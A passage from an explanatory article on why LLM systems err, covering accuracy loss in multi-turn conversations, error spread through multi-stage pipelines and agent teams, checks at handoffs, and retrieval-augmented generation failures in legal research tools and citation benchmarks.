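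Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and divided the loss into a drop in best-case performance (the 90th-percentile score) and a rise in unreliability (the difference between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores). Best-case performance fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only five when the instruction comes in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 50. Its best-case score (the 90th percentile) stays at 100, but its 10th-percentile score falls from 100 to 0, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. With the usual percentile calculation, even two successes in ten would give a best-case score of 100. The measure therefore favours the models, since one with a perfect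 best-case score may solve the problem only occasionally.

Setting the temperature to zero cut unreliability by more than half for complete instructions, but about 30 points remained in the conversations, where a small early difference can alter every later turn. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too soon, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong attempts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. Performance on translation did not drop in the conversations, probably because a model can translate each new batch of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

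Newer models still do worse, to varying degrees, when a question comes in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeated the test with document search on 750 questions that require combining several facts. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. Across ten models, the average score fell by 11.7% when the questions came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but still lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, although its answers varied almost twice as much between runs.

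Part of that loss came from the search, because reworded questions retrieved different passages. But when a conversation and its paired single question both retrieved every needed passage, the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower. The overall loss is much smaller than Laban and colleagues' 39%, but this is weak evidence of progress, since the tasks required only short factual answers and some of the ten models were old.

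Neither test included users who changed their minds, as real users do. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested models on conversations in which users clarified, rejected or revised a request, and on single messages asking for the same final result. Leading models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as a conversation continued.

### A model's own earlier errors

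If a model relies on its own wrong attempts, one error could make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total.

The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave the total as 40 when it should have been 37, and the next word was worth 5, they counted 45 as correct.

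With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Greater model size reduced the effect of conversation length but not that of past errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

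With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each calculation started afresh. Their training may also have helped, because it rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations.

Reasoning may have helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiments but not in Laban and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Sinha and colleagues' models had all the information they needed in every turn and could ignore their earlier answers. Laban and colleagues split the instructions across turns, so the early turns lacked necessary facts and the models had to return to earlier messages to collect the requirements. Reasoning may keep a model from copying its old errors but not from guessing too early.

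### Restating, shortening and starting again

The simplest remedy is to collect all the requirements and send them in a fresh call. Laban and colleagues compared this with restating them inside the conversation, on four of their tasks:

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in a fresh call | 84.4 | 90.9 |
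| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, and repeating the pieces at each turn recovered less. A fresh call with the same requirements recovered nearly all of it, scoring 14 to 18 points higher than restating them at the end of the conversation. The old conversation, with its premature answers, therefore seems to do harm even after the model has everything it needs.

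An application can restate the question automatically. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to misread intentions rather than lack of ability, and adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction. It reports that this significantly reduced the loss across several models. In Handa and Azad's tests, restating the question could eliminate the loss in search programs that first use an LLM to pick out names or keywords, but it recovered only part of the loss in the others.

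For long documents, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts, then answer from that copy in a new, shorter prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had less to gain, and its best improvement was 4 points, on questions about a set of documents. The method works only if the model copies the right facts. Repeating the question at the end of the context takes less computation, but it was less dependable in longer contexts. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues retested stayed 10 and 12 points below their scores for the end position.

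Removing old material can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors in models without reasoning, while asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Deletion was fairly safe in this task because the model needed little from the past except the running total. In other tasks, the deleted text may contain the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against cutting the middle of a context just because models use it less reliably, since it may still contain a fact the model needs.

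Many applications summarize old turns instead of deleting them, a process called compaction. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models used evidence from earlier in a conversation, before and after compaction. GPT-5 was right throughout on 76 of 100 questions. Two small Qwen models got worse as the conversation grew and partly recovered after compaction, while a larger Qwen model kept getting worse.

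A fresh call has the same weakness as a summary, because the model receives only what the restatement includes. If the online shop's pipeline condensed a conversation to "The customer wants to cancel an order and get a refund" and left out that the headphones had arrived, the context for the next call would be short and clear, but the model couldn't tell from it that the returns policy applied.

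## How errors spread from one stage to the next

People often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying its stages' success rates. If each of five stages is right 95% of the time, the estimate is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 20 such stages, it is 36%.

This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, that a wrong result stays wrong, and that every error spoils the final answer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions about agents that work in parallel on separate parts of a task, and shows that a group of n such agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. A group of five agents that each fail 5% of the time would fail 22.6% of the time, or about 4.5 times as often as one agent.

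Errors are often correlated because the same difficult message can make several stages fail, especially if one model runs them all. If each of five stages fails on 5% of messages, the pipeline is right 95% of the time when they all fail on the same messages, and 75% of the time when no two fail on the same message. The usual figure of 77%, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case.

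Later stages may also repair errors. Suppose each stage turns a wrong result into a right one 30% of the time:

share right after a stage = 0.95 × share right before + 0.30 × share wrong before

A five-stage pipeline is then right 87% of the time, and with more stages the figure levels off at about 86%. Some errors are also harmless; a misspelled search query, for example, may still fetch the right policy. If two errors in five have no effect on the final answer, each stage makes a harmful error only 3% of the time, and the five-stage pipeline is right 86% of the time.

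Multiplying the stages' accuracies can also overestimate the accuracy of the whole pipeline. Testers often measure a stage's 95% accuracy on clean inputs, but in a running pipeline the stage receives imperfect output from other stages and may do worse.

### Measuring how far a change travels

QUIVER, the framework by Nilayam and Nayak, measures what happens to a change as it passes from stage to stage. It compares two runs and calculates the distance between their outputs at each stage, using a method that suits the type of output. For categories, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For sets of documents, it is the share of documents that appear in only one of the two sets. For text, it is the difference in meaning.

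The framework's main measure covers an edge, which is a connection between two stages:

edge sensitivity = average of (change in the later output ÷ change in the earlier output)

An edge with a value above 1 amplifies changes, and one below 1 shrinks them. In the refund pipeline, suppose the queries "refund policy for returned order" and "refund policy for cancelled order" are 0.1 apart. They fetch different policies, which are 1 apart, so the ratio is 10. Suppose that in nine other pairs, also 0.1 apart, both queries fetch the same policy, so the ratio is 0. The average ratio is then 1, the same as if the search had passed on every change at its original size, though it did not do so for any pair.

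Occurrence-lift measures how much more often the later output changes when the earlier one has changed:

occurrence-lift = P(later output changes | earlier output changed) − P(later output changes | earlier output did not change)

The search program always returns the same policy for the same query, so its lift in this example is 0.1 − 0, or 0.1. The drafting stage varies its wording even when the policy stays the same. If the draft changes every time the policy changes, but also in 80% of runs with the same policy, the lift is only 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, even though the policy decides whether the customer gets a refund.

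The bifurcation threshold is the smallest change in a stage's output that changes the sequence of stages the pipeline runs, for example by adding a stage or repeating a loop. The refund pipeline always runs the same four stages, so it has no such threshold. Suppose the shop adds a stage that looks up the parcel's location in the warehouse's records, but only when the search returns the cancellation policy. The one-word change in the query now adds a stage, so the threshold for the rewriting stage is at most 0.1. A larger change that keeps the word "returned" might not alter the sequence.

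None of these measures shows whether an output is right. In the last example, the extra step might even make the reply correct by revealing that the parcel has arrived.

Nilayam and Nayak applied the framework to two business assistants in everyday use and to a public question-answering pipeline, with more than 8,200 recorded runs and 32,000 comparisons in total:

| | System P | System Q | Public pipeline |
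|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Parallel intake stages, search, a planner that can loop up to five times | A fast and a slow planner, search, reranking, answer | Two rounds of query writing and search, then answer |
| Recorded runs | 1,500 | 1,497 | 1,500 |
| Repeat pairs that took different paths | 12.9% | 25.1% | 0% |

The data for System P also include 3,183 comparisons in which one stage's output was deliberately altered. The LLM calls in all three pipelines ran at temperature zero, so the differences between repeat runs came from nondeterminism.

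In System P, most changes shrank as they passed from one stage to the next. Two edges had average sensitivities slightly above 1, but 52% to 65% of changes still shrank there. Another 12% to 23% grew by more than half, the largest about sevenfold. Some of the large increases happened when one word in a query changed which documents the search returned, as in the refund example. A change in the rewritten query almost always changed the documents (the lift was 0.994), but the change in the final reply was on average only 37% as large as the change in the query.

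Larger changes did alter the path. When the researchers swapped the rewriting stage's prompt for another version, 37.5% of runs took a different path. They saw no change of path when the query changed by less than 0.25, but few of their tests involved changes below 0.4, so the true threshold may be lower.

System Q's highest average sensitivity was 9, on the edge from the fast planner to the reranker, which reorders search results. The reranker's output varied more than any other stage's, and the answering stage absorbed about two thirds of that variation. This suggested that the reranker added instability for little benefit, so the engineers removed it, after which answers became better, steadier and faster.

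A high average sensitivity does not always mean that changes spread. In the public pipeline, the sensitivity from the first query to the second was 3.2. But the second query changed by 0.28 on average even when the first had not changed, and the published figures imply that it changed by about 0.32 when the first had. Most of the variation therefore arose in the stage that wrote the second query, and dividing it by a small change in the first query produced a large ratio. System Q's sensitivities may be inflated in the same way, since Nilayam and Nayak could not separate each stage's own variation there.

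### What happened to 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked errors instead of changes. In their four-stage pipeline, a Researcher copied figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

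The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. Immediately after the Researcher's stage, a program altered 346 figures, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Their opening example shows how an error can change form. The Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

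The first experiment tried to detect the errors in each stage's output. One detector was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which looked for suspicious figures without access to any sources. The other was a program that compared figures with reference values:

| Output checked | GPT-4o | Comparison program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
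| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Other models' results on the Researcher's output ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for a large Qwen3.5 model. They detected altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a wrong amount for a large company can still look plausible. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. These results will become outdated, but a model without the filings can rely only on plausibility and whatever it learned about the company in training.

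In the last experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the pipeline three ways: with no check, with a check of the final report, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. The handoff checks marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct ones.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
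| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

### How far the experiment supports that conclusion

The final check was designed to detect errors but not correct them, so it could not reduce the number that survived. The 2.3-point difference from having no check is probably due to chance. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back with the right figures.

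The consistency scores have the same problem. Singh and Pawar treat the drop from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with handoff checks as a drawback of checking at handoffs. But the end check did not change the reports, so they should have scored the same as reports with no check, and they scored 0.28 higher. The handoff checks lowered the score by 0.23 compared with no check, which is smaller than that difference.

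The design also favored checking at the first handoff, because every planted error was already present there in its original form and the checks had reference values to compare it with. In real use, the Analyst might miscalculate a growth rate from correct figures, and a check placed before the Analyst could not catch that. Real errors may also be smaller than those in the experiment, which were all at least 5%. The models tested are old, and a current model might flag more of the figures as doubtful, but it could not correct them without the filings.

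Some of the planted errors disappeared from the text as it moved through the pipeline, so the fall in detection does not prove that errors became harder to detect. With no checks, 92.2% of the planted errors were present in the Analyst's output, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report, perhaps because a short report has room for fewer figures. Singh and Pawar report that 23.7% of errors in the first experiment survived undetected, but some of these may also have disappeared from the text. That experiment's pipeline ran on a different model, so we can't use these percentages to work out how many.

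Singh and Pawar also use the results to predict how many errors will get past a series of checks. The checks at the three handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, which leaves "escape rates" of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these gives a predicted rate of 10.6% for the whole series. Yet the checks together flagged only 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all of them.

The prediction fails because the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check flagged 261 of the 346 errors, and the later checks flagged only 5 of the remaining 85. They would have flagged about 48 if the checks' misses had been independent. The 77% calculation also assumed independence, but here the assumption makes the pipeline look safer than it is.

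The low rate at the third handoff is also misleading. The published percentages appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those that had already gone, and the width of their confidence intervals fits that reading. Dividing by the share of errors still present gives a different picture:

| Handoff | Errors still present | Flagged, as a share of all errors | Flagged, as a share of errors present |
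|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column assumes that each flag referred to an error still in the text. The third check performed worse than the others, but it flagged few errors mainly because few were left. The 89.3% escape rate is therefore not evidence that nearly nine in ten errors become unrecoverable once they are in a written report.

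This weakens the advice to devote most resources to the first check. That check flagged nearly every error that any check flagged, but 70.2% of the planted errors were still in the Analyst's output afterward. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check. Most of the second check's flags repeated earlier ones, and the repetition may have prompted the corrections. Running the pipeline with only the first check would test this, but Singh and Pawar did not try it.

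The experiment is still good evidence that comparing figures with a source at each handoff can remove most errors of this kind. The comparison program's steepest fall, from 91.9% to 73.1%, came when the Analyst turned figures into calculations. A program can easily match a copied figure to a filing, but it can check a growth rate only if the pipeline has kept the numbers used to calculate it.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, tested CHARM, a more elaborate system of checks, on a five-stage pipeline that used GPT-4o. CHARM compares each stage's output with the retrieved evidence, tracks shifts in meaning between stages, and looks for unexplained rises in confidence. Mishra planted errors by replacing documents, adding misleading hints or deleting words such as "possibly". CHARM caught 89.4% of these errors and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs, while a check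 of the final output caught 24.3% of the errors. The comparison again favored early checks because it measured the share of errors identified before the final output.

Mishra's small test on natural errors is more informative about where errors start. CHARM flagged 38 of 50 runs that had gone wrong without a planted error. On inspection, 34 of the 38 appeared to contain early errors that later stages had built on. In the 12 unflagged runs, the errors arose only in the last stage, so no earlier check could have caught them. Because the sample contained only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often a later stage repairs an early error. Mishra's definition of a cascading hallucination also excludes repaired errors, because it requires the error to persist or grow.

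### When a later stage can repair an error

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report that errors tend to shrink along a chain of models. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten familiar topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly supported the claims were, from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

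They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. Models corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong, but left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. The models deleted most of the rest.

The score may also have fallen because the models differed. Llama 3 70B's average across the whole experiment matches the average for the third position to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's likewise matches the average for the first. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and Llama third. In a separate test of six orders, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored a worse 0.417 on its own, so seeing earlier answers seems to have improved its score by 0.08 or 0.09. Much of the remaining improvement in the main experiment probably came from ending with a different model.

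A lower hallucination score may not mean a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-model chains. One part of the hallucination score penalizes any claim that doesn't resemble an item on a list of reference facts, so a model can lower its score by leaving out true details missing from the list.

The two chains differed in whether the later models could check what they received. The Analyst in Singh and Pawar's pipeline could not detect that a cost figure was wrong, but a model that receives a faulty account of photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. A later stage can repair an error only if it has some information about the right answer that does not come from the earlier stage.

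A model can repeat an earlier model's error even when it has the evidence to correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single handoff, in which one model drafts an answer and another gives the final one. The researchers gave the second model all the evidence it needed and compared its answers with and without the draft, using five sets of questions and five receiving models. Of the 2,667 questions that the receiving models answered correctly on their own, the draft caused them to get 297 (11.1%) wrong. For one combination of model and question set, the rate was 32%. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined, the second model had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

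The average of 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong draft because it includes questions where the draft was right. On a task of writing database queries, 92 drafts were wrong. GPT-4o-mini solved 17 of those problems without the draft but only 6 with it.

Gong and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably prevented the errors. They labeled the draft as unverified tool output, told the second model to prioritize the evidence, and had it answer before it received the draft. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others. In many cases the reasoning cited the correct evidence, but the model still adopted the draft's answer.

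Removing all drafts would not help, because correct ones are useful. On the database task, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a right one lowered it by about 21. Suppose a detector flags some drafts as wrong, and a share q of the flagged drafts really are. Removing them is worthwhile only if:

q × 10.9 > (1 − q) × 21

This requires q to be above about 66%. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, removing a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points, so the detector had to be right about 94% of the time.

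Even a wrong draft can help. Gong and colleagues studied 87 wrong drafts that a second model received from Kimi K2.6, a more capable model. These drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the second model could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. The drafts that helped usually contained the right answer in their reasoning, despite reaching the wrong conclusion.

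In the online shop, a final stage given every policy could correct a wrongful refusal, but the model might still approve it. The experiment used complete evidence and short, easy-to-mark answers, so the rate in a real refund pipeline could be higher or lower.

### Errors in teams of agents

Agents can also work side by side or exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program joins their results without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinating agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In decentralized teams, the agents discuss the task, and hybrid teams combine a coordinator with discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and overall computing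 budget.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for centralized teams and 17.0% for independent teams.

Different agents can often research separate parts of a financial question, such as company filings and recent news. In the planning tasks, however, later steps depended on earlier ones. To make a wall block, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the block. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up part of the team's budget, so some of its failures came from wasted effort and not from errors spreading.

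Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's log. These estimates are the study's best-known figures, reported as error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralized teams. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites both as error amplification, which is easy to misread as a rise in the failure rate. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. On the planning tasks, the single agent already failed 43.2% of the time, so a 17-fold rise in failures was impossible. Independent teams failed 83% of those tasks, or 1.9 times as many.

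Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Current models probably exceed 45% on more tasks, which would leave fewer cases where adding agents helps.

In teams that exchange messages repeatedly, an error can also return to an agent that has already dropped it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for an error to spread in the early rounds:

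β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error passes along one connection in each round, δ is the rate at which an agent recovers from it, and ρ(A) is a number that rises as the team becomes more densely connected. For three agents that all message one another, ρ(A) is 2. If β is 0.10 and δ is 0.15, the error spreads, because β × ρ(A) is 0.20, which is more than δ. If δ rises to 0.25, the error dies out. In a pipeline that only passes text forward, ρ(A) is 0. An error can still reach every later stage, but it cannot return to an earlier one.

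The paper found that errors spread quickly in teams built around a central agent and more slowly in decentralized ones. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams amplified errors less than teams of independent agents did. Both findings can be right, because a central agent that accepts a false claim can pass it to the whole team, while one that compares the agents' results may stop it.

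## What supplying sources fixes and what it leaves

A model that has the relevant document can copy a fact instead of guessing it, and can correct an error from an earlier stage. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such documents automatically. It helps most with facts that are rare in the training data, have changed since training, or were never public, such as a shop's internal refund rules. If the model cites the passages it used, a reader can also check the answer.

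RAG can produce a wrong answer even when every document in the collection is genuine, and each of its five steps can fail in a different way.

### From document to citation

First, a program splits the documents into short passages, which take up less of the prompt and are easier to match to a question than whole documents. Suppose the online shop's help page contains the sentence "We do not refund delivered orders, unless the customer returns the goods within 30 days." If the split falls at the comma, a search that returns only the first passage gives the model the rule without the exception. Many systems let neighboring passages overlap to prevent this.

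Second, a search program compares the query with every passage and picks the closest matches. At this step, the word "cancelled" brought up the wrong policy for the customer with the headphones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error in a legal research tool. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

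Third, many systems rerank the matches with a slower, more thorough program and keep only the top few. Suppose the shop's collection still includes last year's returns policy, which allowed seven days instead of 30. The two versions have almost the same wording, so they are about equally relevant to the question. If the old one ranks first, the system refuses a return from a customer whose headphones arrived nine days ago. A date filter would prevent this, but only if someone has recorded that the old policy no longer applies.

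Fourth, the software inserts the chosen passages into the context, and the model has to interpret them. The customer may have ordered the headphones five weeks ago and received them last week. Even with the right policy in its context, the model could count the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery and refuse the refund.

Fifth, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. It might reply, "You can return the headphones within 30 days, and we will pay the postage," and cite the returns policy, which has nothing about postage. The link works and the policy is current, so a program that checks only whether the cited document exists will approve the reply.

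Comparing the draft with the retrieved passages can catch the last two errors but not the first three, in which the draft follows correctly from the wrong passages.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal publishers were among the first to market RAG as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

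They tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. They publicly registered all 202 questions before the test to avoid choosing ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

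An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
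| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. Ask Practical Law AI kept its overall hallucination rate as low as Lexis+ AI's by leaving most questions without a complete answer. Its search covered only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not court decisions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

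Some of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to detect. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had found a ban on grocery stores potentially unenforceable, when the court in the cited case had reversed that finding. In both examples, the cited case was real and on the right subject.

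Magesh and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the documents the tool had retrieved to identify the causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw's tool. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool often had suitable documents but misread them. An answer can have several causes, and these are informed guesses because the products are closed.

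All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without documents. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of retrieval, because the tools also had their own software and instructions, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates do not represent everyday research.

The figures are out of date, but people still quote them as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that legal RAG systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before Magesh and colleagues published their results. The vendors' advertising has changed too. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarizes a review by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris,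 who found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

Later tests have examined models on legal work instead of retesting those products. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. They gave models the two laws, then altered details such as dates and exceptions to test whether misleading text would change their answers. Verified sources reliably helped with medical questions, but on legal ones the models struggled to distinguish useful citations from misleading ones. Larger models were more likely to accept false text that looked authoritative. Most of the models were small, and the only commercial one was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

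The legal AI company Harvey has since tested stronger models on writing briefs, and let them search real case law in part of the test. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside and conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Outdated law was thus still a problem two years after the tests by Magesh and colleagues, though Hicks gives no rate to compare with the 2024 results.

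### Real sources, unsupported claims

Search can greatly improve a model's accuracy on factual questions. In a test by Google, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of questions correctly from memory and 73.2% with web search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The memory and search scores come from separate sets of questions, so the gains are approximate. When answering from a supplied document, neither model scored above 69%.

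*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the hallucinations that remain after search. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

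Outside programming, a judging system based on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims and looks for the source each one cites. It then opens the full text, including PDFs, and judges whether the most relevant 1,500 words or so support the claim. It can search up to five times before it decides. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For example, one claim correctly cited a paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

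Programming answers rarely include citations, so the judge instead checks for invented software packages, functions and settings, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
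| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost 30%. But it didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where the rate rose by two points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

On the research questions, search eliminated most of the incorrect references but a smaller share of the claims that the source did not support. Without search, 38.6% of Claude's claims cited a source that did not exist or gave the wrong details for a real one, and with it 7.0% did. For GPT-5.2 the figure fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A search result usually gives a paper's title and authors, which is enough for a correct reference. Checking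 a detail requires the full text, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found.

Claude's advantage may come from the kinds of sources it cited rather than from more careful reading. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited encyclopedia-style pages more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and summarize correctly, but they are weaker sources for many research questions.

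A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, and a model without search has to produce its citations from memory, so these rates do not mean that 30% or 38% of what the models wrote was false. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human graders 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

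The legal rate also can't be compared directly with Magesh and colleagues' results, even though Fan and colleagues reused many of the same questions, because Westlaw's 33% is a share of answers and Claude's 33% is a share of claims. If a third of claims failed independently, about 86% of answers with five claims would contain at least one failure. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

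Outside programming, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The models tested date from late 2025, and several newer generations have replaced them. Newer and larger models did better in this test, so current ones probably have lower error rates. The gap between finding a source and representing it correctly may last longer, because better search only helps with finding sources.

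Companies may be legally responsible for what their systems generate from sources. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Voss reports that the court treated the summary as Google's "own statement" and not as a search result.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

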